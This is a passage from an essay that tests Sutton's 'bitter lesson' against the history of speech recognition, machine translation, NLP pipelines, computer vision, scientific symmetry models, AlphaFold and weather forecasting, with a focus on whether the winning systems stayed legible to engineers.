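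Harpy borrowed from a statistical system, Dragon, which James Baker had demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Dragon used a Markov model and examined every path through its network. It got 51% of sentences wrong over a variety of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but was five to ten times slower. Harpy's developers kept the single network and the practice of delaying decisions, but they pruned the search. They also dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, as Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains. IBM was developing its own statistical recogniser at the time, outside the programme.

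Erman and colleagues offer three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. It was efficient enough to search more possibilities, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. It had better rules for the sounds between words. Its developers had also spent more time debugging and tuning it. Only the broader search clearly fits Sutton's account, and the better rules count against it. Reddy, who worked on both systems, called the programme one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system faster and more accurate.

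Sutton's version better describes what came next. Hearsay-II's developers expected Harpy's simple network to have trouble with more complex kinds of knowledge, and they hoped their design would spread to other problems. Speech researchers instead followed Dragon and Harpy in using one network and one search procedure, and they restored the use of probabilities. By the late 1980s Carnegie Mellon's own Sphinx system used hidden Markov models. It recognised 94% of words on a task with a 997-word vocabulary and a moderately restrictive grammar, from speakers who were not in its training data.

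### What a person can read in a hidden Markov model

*Speech Recognition* (2013), a handbook chapter, credits the standard statistical framework to Baker and to teams at IBM and AT&T. Frederick Jelinek led the IBM group. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that only four of its early members knew anything about speech. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*, treat recognition as a decoding problem. Given the sound A, the program looks for the word sequence W that maximises

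P(A|W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which comes from a hidden Markov model. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which comes from a language model. In Jelinek's day, language models usually predicted each word from the previous one or two.

An invented model of the word "so" illustrates the calculation. It has two states, one for the s and one for the vowel. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only a series of short frames of sound, which in this example either hiss or hum. A frame in the s state hisses with probability 0.9 and hums with probability 0.1. In the vowel state, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. After a frame of s, the next frame is s again with probability 0.6 or the vowel with probability 0.4. Once the vowel begins, the speaker never returns to the s.

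Suppose the frames are hiss, hiss, hum. The word has to start with the s and end with the vowel, so there are two possible paths.

| Path | Probability of the moves | Probability of the sounds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, s, vowel | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 | 0.1555 |
| s, vowel, vowel | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 0.0576 |

The probability of these sounds given "so" is the sum, 0.2131. Suppose a similar model for "though" gives 0.12, and the language model, based on the previous words, gives "so" a probability of 0.02 and "though" 0.05. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives final scores of 0.0043 for "so" and 0.0060 for "though", so the program writes "though". If the speaker actually said "so", an engineer can see that the sound model gave the right word a higher probability but the language model's probabilities outweighed this. The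 engineer can also see that the s most likely lasted two frames.

Real recognisers were much harder to read than this. They used thousands of states, because a vowel sounds different after an m than after a t. Each state described its sounds with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves over dozens of measurements. Software fitted the curves to recordings, and individual curves had no names or meanings. An engineer could tell which phoneme the program had assigned to each moment and look up or change any word in its pronunciation dictionary, but could learn little from the curves.

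Jelinek is famous for a quip, quoted in Rogers's slides, that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. His favourite adjective for his own language models was "moronic", according to the linguist Mark Liberman (myl, 2010) in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*. But IBM's successors went on using linguists' work, in the form of phonemes and pronunciation dictionaries, for decades.

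### Neural networks take over speech

The Switchboard part of Hub5'00, a test made from recorded telephone conversations, lets us compare these methods over ten years. The figures below are word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Every system was trained on about 300 hours of transcribed speech.

| Year | System | Phoneme states and pronunciation dictionary | Word error rate |
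|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures | Yes | 23.6% |
| 2011 | Hidden Markov model with a deep network | Yes | 16.1% |
| 2013 | Improved version of the same combination | Yes | 12.6% |
| 2014 | Deep Speech, end to end | No | 20.0% |
| 2018 | Best system with a hidden Markov model | Yes | 8.3% |
| 2019 | End to end, with SpecAugment | No | 6.8% |
| 2021 | IBM, end to end | No | 5.0% |

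Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported both 2011 results in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a network that estimated which of 9,304 states each frame belonged to, and kept the rest of the system. This cut errors by about a third. Even when the older system was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, it made slightly more errors (17.1%) than the network did with 309 hours. The comparison is unusually clean, but it is weak evidence of how much legibility reduces accuracy, because the mixtures were already close to unreadable and people could still inspect the phoneme states, the dictionary and the language model after the change.

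End-to-end systems replaced the phoneme states and the dictionary with a single network that turns sound into letters or pieces of words, often with help from a separate language model. When Awni Hannun and colleagues at Baidu introduced Deep Speech in 2014, it did much worse than the older combination when trained on 300 hours of speech, and it needed about 2,300 hours to reach an error rate of 12.6%. Five years later Daniel Park and colleagues at Google beat the best older system on the same 300 hours by using SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of each recording during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one part. By 2021 IBM's system had about the same error rate as the 5.1% IBM had measured for professional transcribers.

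This looks like Sutton's pattern, but the systems on both sides of the 2019 comparison relied on large neural networks, so legible and opaque methods weren't really competing. The move to end-to-end systems also made some errors harder to fix. If a recogniser with a dictionary kept getting a surname wrong, an engineer could add the correct pronunciation. With an end-to-end system, the engineer has to collect recordings, or give the program a list of words to favour and hope that this doesn't cause new errors.

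### Machine translation

Machine translation began with hand-written rules. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. Later systems used the same approach on a much larger scale. SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force used from 1970, looked up each word in a dictionary, analysed the structure of the sentence and rearranged the result for the target language. If it chose the wrong meaning of a word, a linguist could find the entry or rule responsible.

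Jelinek's group at IBM applied its speech formula to translation. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Peter Brown and colleagues trained a program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. The program estimated how likely each English word was to produce each French word, and used a language model to favour good English. People could read the resulting table, which gave "le" as the most likely translation of "the", with a probability of 0.61. It also listed "bravo" as the translation of "hear", with a probability of 0.992, because Canadian members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" Anyone who reads the entry can see the source of the error, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

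IBM's statistical program translated only 48% of 73 test sentences acceptably. After several years' work, its successor, Candide, was still not clearly ahead of the rule-based SYSTRAN in DARPA's 1993 evaluation. Candide scored higher for fluency (0.58 to 0.54), but SYSTRAN scored higher for adequacy, which measures how well a translation conveys the meaning (0.74 to 0.67).

In a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Google's statistical system scored 51.3 for Arabic to English, while SYSTRAN's rule-based system scored 10.8. The evaluation used BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with human translations. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that BLEU underrates rule-based systems, because a correct translation may use different words from the human one. That probably explains some of the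 gap, but hardly all of it. Google had much more text and compute than IBM had in 1990, and by 2007 it was training language models on up to two trillion words.

Systems of this period translated phrases rather than single words, using a phrase table that listed phrases in one language with their possible translations and probabilities. An engineer could look up a bad translation and delete it, but the table might have tens of millions of entries, and nobody could read them all or predict how the entries would combine in a long sentence.

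Neural translation systems did away with the phrase table. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a BLEU score of 34.8 for English to French, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. The best phrase-based system still scored higher, at 37.0. Two years later, Google reported that a neural system made 60% fewer translation errors on average than its phrase-based service, though its human judges saw only isolated, fairly simple sentences.

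In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles examined how this result depended on the amount of training data. With about 0.4 million words of training text for English to Spanish, a neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and a phrase-based system scored 16.4. With 386 million words, the neural system scored 31.1, slightly above the 30.4 of a phrase-based system with an extra-large language model. As in the toy calculation in the first section, the more structured system started far ahead but gained less from scale.

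A neural translator uses attention to weight the source words as it writes each new word. Some engineers hoped these weights would replace the old alignments between words, but Koehn and Knowles found that they were sometimes a poor substitute. In one German–English system, the weights were consistently off by one word, although the translations were good. An engineer who trusted the weights would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the system worked.

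General language models have now displaced many specialised translation systems too. In *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* (2024), Tom Kocmi and colleagues found that general-purpose models were among the best systems for most language pairs in the field's main annual competition.

### Parsers and taggers

Programs that analysed text for other purposes also used to work in stages. A tagger labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, a parser drew a diagram of the sentence, and another component marked the names of people and places. A final program used these results to answer a question or classify a document. When it gave a wrong answer, a developer could check the diagram and see, for instance, that the parser had attached "with a telescope" to the wrong verb.

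In *SQuAD* (2016), Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and a baseline program that used parts of such a pipeline. The program ranked candidate answers with logistic regression, partly on features taken from sentence diagrams, and scored 51.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. In 2018 Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, a network that first learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text and then received some training on each task. BERT scored 91.8 on the same measure without a parser or tagger.

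SQuAD's baseline was immature, so it exaggerates the gap. It was also hard to read because it had about 180 million features, although each one had a meaning. Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić ran a better test in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding?* (2021). They trained BERT and similar networks to parse sentences before training them on other language tasks, and found that this made little consistent difference. If parsing no longer helps, developers have no performance reason to keep a parser. They could still keep a separate one as a check, but it would not show how the network reached its answer.

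The networks may not have discarded grammar, however. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained small programs, called probes, to predict grammatical labels from BERT's internal numbers. They reported that parts of speech were easiest to recover from earlier layers, sentence structure from later ones, and relations of meaning from layers later still. This post hoc interpretability recovers some of what people could once read directly. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so its output is weaker evidence of how the system works than a diagram that the next stage depended on.

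### Do language models confirm the lesson?

Modern language models use vast amounts of compute and contain hardly any hand-written grammar, so many people consider them the best example of the bitter lesson since AlphaZero. Rogers doubts that they fit even the soft reading of the essay, the one about the past, and questions whether they succeeded without human knowledge. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves what Rogers calls a "giant loophole" for the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training text.

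She objects mainly to the analogy with games. A Go program can generate as many games as its developers have the computing power to run, covering any position, and the rules determine who won. But somebody has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Scaling up a language model has therefore increased its dependence on human knowledge. She thinks text written by other models doesn't remove this dependence, because those models also learned from people. In her slides, she adds that a model can learn from such text what a summary looks like but can't get new facts to put in it.

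Rogers also argues that developers have found a new way to do task-specific engineering, by choosing training text for its effect on selected benchmarks. In her view, researchers used to write hundreds of patterns by hand, and developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. One of her examples is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics to which OpenAI had privileged access. This is weak evidence, because access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. She also acknowledges reports that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without such access.

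The comparison with hand-written patterns is only partly right. Someone who selects documents influences what a model learns, but doesn't have to know what it will learn from them, as someone writing a rule must. Still, Rogers makes a good case against the hard reading, since developers would not put so much effort into choosing text if language models needed only compute.

Sutton has doubts about whether language models belong on his list. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of available text and then lose to systems that learn from experience, by acting and observing the results, an outcome that would confirm the lesson.

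Patel suggested that a language model might be the right starting point for learning from experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He conceded that one could start from human knowledge in principle, but said that this has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into that approach. "Always" seems too strong given the history of Stockfish. Later in the interview he was more cautious, calling the lesson an observation about one period of 70 years that need not apply to the next 70.

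In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask argues that Sutton ignores how much computation it would take to learn from scratch. Trask leads OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to use private data without handing it over. He argues that human text contains the results of billions of years of evolution and a long history of culture. He estimates that relearning all this might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, while current models use around 10²⁶. That is a 10²⁴-fold difference, or about 80 doublings. If the price of compute halved every two years, it would take 160 years before a training run of that size cost the same as one today.

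The estimate is very rough, and it assumes that a machine would have to repeat evolution's search, most of which had nothing to do with intelligence. AlphaZero didn't need to repeat the history of chess. Under Sutton's proposal, people would also still design the learning method, so the search wouldn't start where evolution did. But Trask's objection to the hard reading needs only a much weaker claim, that inherited knowledge can save so much compute that a developer who refuses it loses. He proposes access to far more human data, including hospital and company records. He estimates that the world's digitised data is about a billion times what current models use, but he treats all of it as human knowledge, and much of it must be video, duplicates and machine logs.

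This disagreement matters little for the argument about transparency. If Rogers is right, language models are no longer a clear example of general methods beating human knowledge, so premise 1 loses its most famous recent case. But premise 2 is about whether people can follow the winning system, and the models that displaced parsers and phrase tables are opaque even if their knowledge came from human-written text.

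Language models don't store the knowledge they get from text in a readable form. When a linguist added a grammar rule to Harpy, the rule became a set of paths that someone could find in the network. When a developer adds a grammar book to a language model's training data, training makes tiny changes to billions of numbers, and no particular group of them corresponds to any one page. The training data is also too large for anyone to read. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute more than 80,000 years.

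Rogers writes that developers don't know which rarer patterns of language their data covers, so they can't tell what is missing until a model fails. Sutton made a similar point to Patel, saying that nobody really knows what information these models have received, which makes them "so uncontrolled, so unknown" and a poor way to do science. Rogers wants more work on data attribution, which traces a model's output to the texts that influenced it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared a theme with the output rather than its wording. A developer can learn from such passages where some of the model's knowledge probably came from, but not how the model combined it to produce an answer.

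## Computer vision and scientific prediction

Computer vision is the last of Sutton's four examples. He writes that early methods searched for edges or used hand-designed features, and that "today all this is discarded". Error rates support his claim, but the discarded programs were harder to understand than his summary suggests, and the networks that first replaced them kept an important piece of human design. In science, where researchers often know exact facts about a problem, building those facts into a network has sometimes made it improve faster with compute.

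### Features designed by hand

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Until about 2012, most programs that recognised objects processed this grid in stages. Many began with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which the computer scientist David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT divides a small patch of the picture into 16 cells. In each cell it measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction, then totals the changes for each of eight directions. This describes the patch with 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which barely change if the whole scene gets brighter.

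The next stage summarised thousands of these lists. In a simple version, software sorted patches from the training pictures into groups of similar ones, known as visual words, and counted how often each word occurred in a new picture. A classifier then multiplied each count by a weight and added up the results. If 30 patches of a photograph match word 17, and the zebra classifier gives that word a weight of 0.2, those patches add 6 points to the zebra score. If the program wrongly labels the photograph "zebra", an engineer can trace the 6 points back to those patches and find that they all lie on a striped deckchair.

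So people could check where the evidence came from and how much each part contributed. But software had formed the visual words, and they had no names. The strongest programs were even harder to interpret because they replaced counts of visual words with Fisher vectors. These record how a picture's patches differ on average from many typical patches, and can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers per picture.

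Even hand-designed features could confuse their users and require post hoc interpretability. In *HOGgles* (2013), Carl Vondrick and colleagues converted features closely related to SIFT back into images to find out why object detectors made strange mistakes. One detector had labelled a patch of water as a car, and the water looked like a car in the reconstructed image.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

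ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Between 2010 and 2017 its organisers ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test picture and made an error only if none was right. The figures below come from the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and for the last two years from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

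| Year | Winner | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | SIFT and similar features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

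A trained person makes about 5% errors on this task, though that estimate rests mainly on one annotator's work.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned directly from the colours of the pixels. The runner-up in 2012 used Fisher vectors and made 26.2% errors, almost ten percentage points more. AlexNet's 16.4% came from the same training pictures, so extra data doesn't explain the gap. (With additional pictures it reached 15.3%.)

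Yann LeCun and colleagues had already published a well-known convolutional network in 1998. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" such networks until the 2012 contest. This fits Sutton's account well, because an approach that most researchers had set aside won once it had enough compute and data.

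The result is weaker evidence about legibility. Engineers lost the ability to trace a score back through a sum of patches, but much of the older system was already unreadable, as with the Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition. Understanding networks also helped the next winner, Clarifai, whose developers chose their designs with a technique that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had invented to visualise what each layer of a network responds to. The technique had exposed faults in AlexNet's first layers. This is a small piece of evidence for Soares's view that researchers who understood networks better could also make them more capable.

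### Convolution

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. In a single row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, where the 7 marks an edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 7, 0, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

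The structure of a convolutional network builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Both assumptions greatly reduce how much the network has to learn. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour picture needs 150,528.

Training sets the weights in a convolutional network, which may contain thousands of filters in many layers. People can recognise edges and patches of colour in the first layer's filters. In later layers, each filter combines the outputs of many earlier ones, and knowing that the network applies it across the whole image doesn't explain what it detects.

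### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google removed most of this structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the kind of network that developers already used for text. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16. The transformer uses attention, which computes for every pair of patches how much one should influence the other. At the start of training it had no information about which patches were neighbours, but it learned this during training, and the numbers that represent each patch's position came to reflect the rows and columns of the grid.

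The outcome depended on the amount of data. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. It overtook them when trained on 303 million labelled pictures from an internal Google collection. One transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute when both learned from 9 million pictures, but better when both learned from 90 million. Transformers also needed only about a quarter to half as much training compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where an inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system.

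The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) repeats that conclusion in nearly the same words and adds that newer graphics processors have widened the transformers' lead. But later comparisons suggest that convolution held networks back less than the 2020 results implied.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised a convolutional network and found that it matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size, even after training on a large image collection. Swin transformers restore some of the local structure that the 2020 design removed, so the paper didn't test its network against a transformer without that structure. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) came closer to that test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained NFNets, an older family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared them with published results for transformers.

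| Network | Type | Training compute (hours on one core of a Google TPU-v4 chip) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Accuracy here counts only the program's first answer. The convolutional network reached 90.4% with an extra technique in its final training. The comparison isn't exact, because the transformers trained on a slightly smaller dataset and NFNets suit this chip better than others. *CoAtNet* (2021), a hybrid of convolution and attention, was also competitive, reaching 90.88% with a third less compute than ViT-G/14.

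Smith and colleagues say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. This supports only part of Sutton's essay, since he also says that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress. On this evidence, convolution did not inhibit progress. It helped networks when data were scarce and made little difference when data were plentiful.

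Like the match between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, these comparisons test how much human knowledge the winner needed. None of them compares a legible system with an opaque one, because people can't follow how either kind of network works.

### Brooks and Whiteson

Sutton wrote in 2019 that modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Two of his critics used this concession against him.

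Brooks replied that convolution is itself designed by humans. People chose it because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and he thought that making a network learn this would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He was wrong about this, at least for classifying photographs. The vision transformer has since learned most of its spatial structure from data and, on a large collection of images, used less compute than the convolutional networks of the time.

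Brooks's objection about data has held up better. He discussed a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. He said that people don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red, and that networks lack colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different light. He argued that trying to teach a network this with a huge labelled collection would mean putting human knowledge into the labels instead of the program.

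In 2020 Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, without Google's 303 million pictures. They relied partly on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones. People choose these alterations because they know that a dog is still a dog in a different part of the frame or under different light. Augmentation adds this knowledge through the training data, including some that convolution had built into the network.

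Labels have become less important. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures, and a simple classifier using its output reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. People still had to design the training task and a way of selecting the pictures, but these choices apply to pictures in general and contain much less knowledge about particular objects than a label such as "stop sign" does. Brooks is right that the human work moved, but the amount of task-specific work also fell.

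Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, went further than Brooks in a Twitter thread in March 2019. He argued that researchers have always tried many ways of building in knowledge and discarded most of them, and that modern AI depends on the few that survived. He found Sutton's word "only" arbitrary, because Sutton treated convolution as general enough to be acceptable without saying where the limit lies. Whiteson thought the question was which knowledge to build in, and how and when to use it, rather than whether to build any in. He thought the complexity of the world made built-in knowledge more necessary, since search and learning would otherwise have too many possibilities to consider.

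The transformer results count against Whiteson's example, since vision turned out not to need convolution. They don't refute his general claim, because the transformer's design also reflects choices that survived long trial and error. But if every successful design counts as human knowledge, no result could refute his claim. The only way to test it is to specify a piece of knowledge and compare results with and without it.

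A commenter on Brooks's post suggested looking for knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution meets this standard only roughly for photographs, because the sky is usually at the top, while some facts in physics meet it exactly.

### Symmetry in science

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, a force that pointed north points west with the same strength. A network that guarantees this behaviour is called equivariant. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), which means that rotating the input x by g has the same effect as rotating the output. An ordinary network can learn to do this approximately through augmentation, which is training on randomly rotated copies of each molecule.

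Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, collected scientists' reactions to Sutton in his online notes. The physicist Kyle Cranmer pointed to lattice field theory, in which researchers simulate subatomic particles on a grid. He called such problems almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning, but said networks could solve them when researchers enforced the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested Sutton's lesson holds mainly in fields where people know little for certain or can't easily put their knowledge into equations. That would explain why building in grammar rules worked badly and building in rotational symmetry worked well, but both remarks are brief opinions.

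*The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) discusses NequIP, an equivariant network that predicts the forces between atoms. For water and ice, NequIP trained on 133 arrangements of atoms matched an earlier model trained on 133,500. This is NequIP's best case, and the two models also differed in other ways. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) argues more broadly that most studies compare models at a single amount of data and don't check whether something that accompanies the symmetry, such as a smaller effective network, produced the gain.

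Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help at first, so an advantage on small datasets doesn't contradict him unless it lasts as compute grows. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether it lasts, using simulated collisions between solid objects. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict where the objects would be a moment later, with compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations. The equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary one's at every budget. At the rate the ordinary transformer was improving, it would have needed about 13 times as much compute to match the equivariant one.

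The advantage neither grew nor clearly shrank. Augmentation let the ordinary network match the equivariant one when data were scarce, after thousands of passes through the same examples, but it didn't help when data were plentiful, and the equivariant network stayed ahead. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical calculations, and report that actual training times could differ by up to a factor of ten for the same count. The equivariant network ran less efficiently on their hardware, so slow code could cancel most of the saving.

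*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports evidence more damaging to Sutton's account. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict molecules' energies and the forces on their atoms. For each kind, the error fell as a power of compute, error = F × C^(−γ), where F is a constant, C is compute and a larger γ means faster improvement.

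| Network | Built-in rotational structure | γ | Fall in error when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.14 | 9% |
| MC-EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 11% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.26 | 16% |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that rotate with the molecule | 0.40 | 24% |

The networks with more built-in structure gained more from each doubling of compute, unlike the hand-built design in the first section's toy calculation, which lost because it gained less than its rival. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours of training instead of theoretical calculations. Neither augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry changed the unconstrained network's γ.

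However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for instance, processes groups of four atoms at once. eSEN provides a cleaner comparison, because allowing it to use more detailed shapes also increased γ while its basic design stayed the same. The unconstrained network was not a transformer, because ordinary transformers trained unstably on this task. Each model also had to fit on a single graphics processor, and neither study comes near the scale of the largest language models.

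Researchers still disagree about what happens at larger scales. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work suggesting that exact symmetry may hinder scaling, and calls for more side-by-side comparisons. It also points out that large companies are often shorter of people's time to develop and debug models than of any other resource, so a simpler network may be the better choice even if it needs more compute.

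All these networks are opaque. Built-in structure guarantees a property of the output but doesn't make the calculation readable. If an equivariant network predicts a force of strength 2, a chemist knows that it will still predict 2 when the molecule rotates, but not why it predicted 2 instead of 3. The results from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore weaken the claim that general methods always overtake designs with built-in knowledge, but they don't show that legible designs can compete. They show that a restriction need not make a network scale worse. A restriction imposed for readability still might, because it could exclude correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

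### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of a developer removing a symmetry. Before it, many biologists used programs such as Rosetta, which scored possible shapes by adding up named energy terms for effects such as hydrogen bonds. AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than its rivals in the field's main competition in 2020. People could read Rosetta's terms but not AlphaFold's calculations, so the opaque system won. Its design still drew on knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold 2 compared related proteins to find parts that had evolved together, and the component that placed the atoms was equivariant.

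AlphaFold 3, released by DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs in 2024, dropped the equivariant part. It starts with randomly placed atoms, gradually moves them into position, and learns about rotation from augmentation. It also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) calls AlphaFold 3 the most notable example of a wider trend, in which developers have found that augmentation gives similar results with simpler code and less computation. *Zatom-1* (2026) mentions another example, TABASCO, a network without built-in symmetry that generates chemically valid drug-like molecules as reliably as equivariant networks do.

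AlphaFold 3 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because much else changed at the same time and nobody has published a version that differs only in its symmetry. It still compares related proteins, though this plays a smaller role. It also sometimes breaks basic rules of chemistry, and in one test about 4% of its predictions contained a mirror-image error. The trend doesn't extend to every task either. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) calls symmetric designs relatively uncontroversial when the output is a single property that rotation leaves unchanged, because they then add little overhead.

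The change left legibility about where it was. Biologists couldn't read why AlphaFold 2 chose a particular fold, and they can't with AlphaFold 3.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a better test of transparency, because the established models rest on equations that scientists understand. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of fluid motion, heat and moisture to each. If it predicts a cold night, a meteorologist can see how much of the cooling came from heat escaping into a clear sky and how much from cold air blowing in. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, and scientists have to tune approximate formulas for clouds too small for the boxes, but every major term has a physical meaning. These hand-built models have also improved for decades as faster computers allowed smaller boxes.

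GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, learned from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and contains no equations of motion. It makes a 10-day forecast by repeating this prediction 40 times. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) advances the weather about seven and a half minutes at a time, so the same forecast takes 1,920 steps. GraphCast was more accurate than the ECMWF model on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced its forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

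Forecasting agencies have since adopted such models. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, and in July it added a version that produces many possible forecasts. It reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based forecasts on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. NOAA said one 16-day forecast used 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based equivalent. The new model predicted the tracks of tropical storms more accurately at longer range, but it predicted their strength less accurately.

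Both agencies kept their physics-based models, and the learned models still depend on them. The learned models were trained on data from a physics-based model that filled the gaps between past observations, and each new forecast normally starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a similar model helped to produce. NOAA also combines the two kinds of forecast and says the combination beats either alone. Much of the knowledge in the learned models came from the older method, as it did for the Stockfish network that learned from positions scored by search.

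Physics-based weather models also keep an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model beat leading learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate such records, presumably because their training data contained nothing as extreme.

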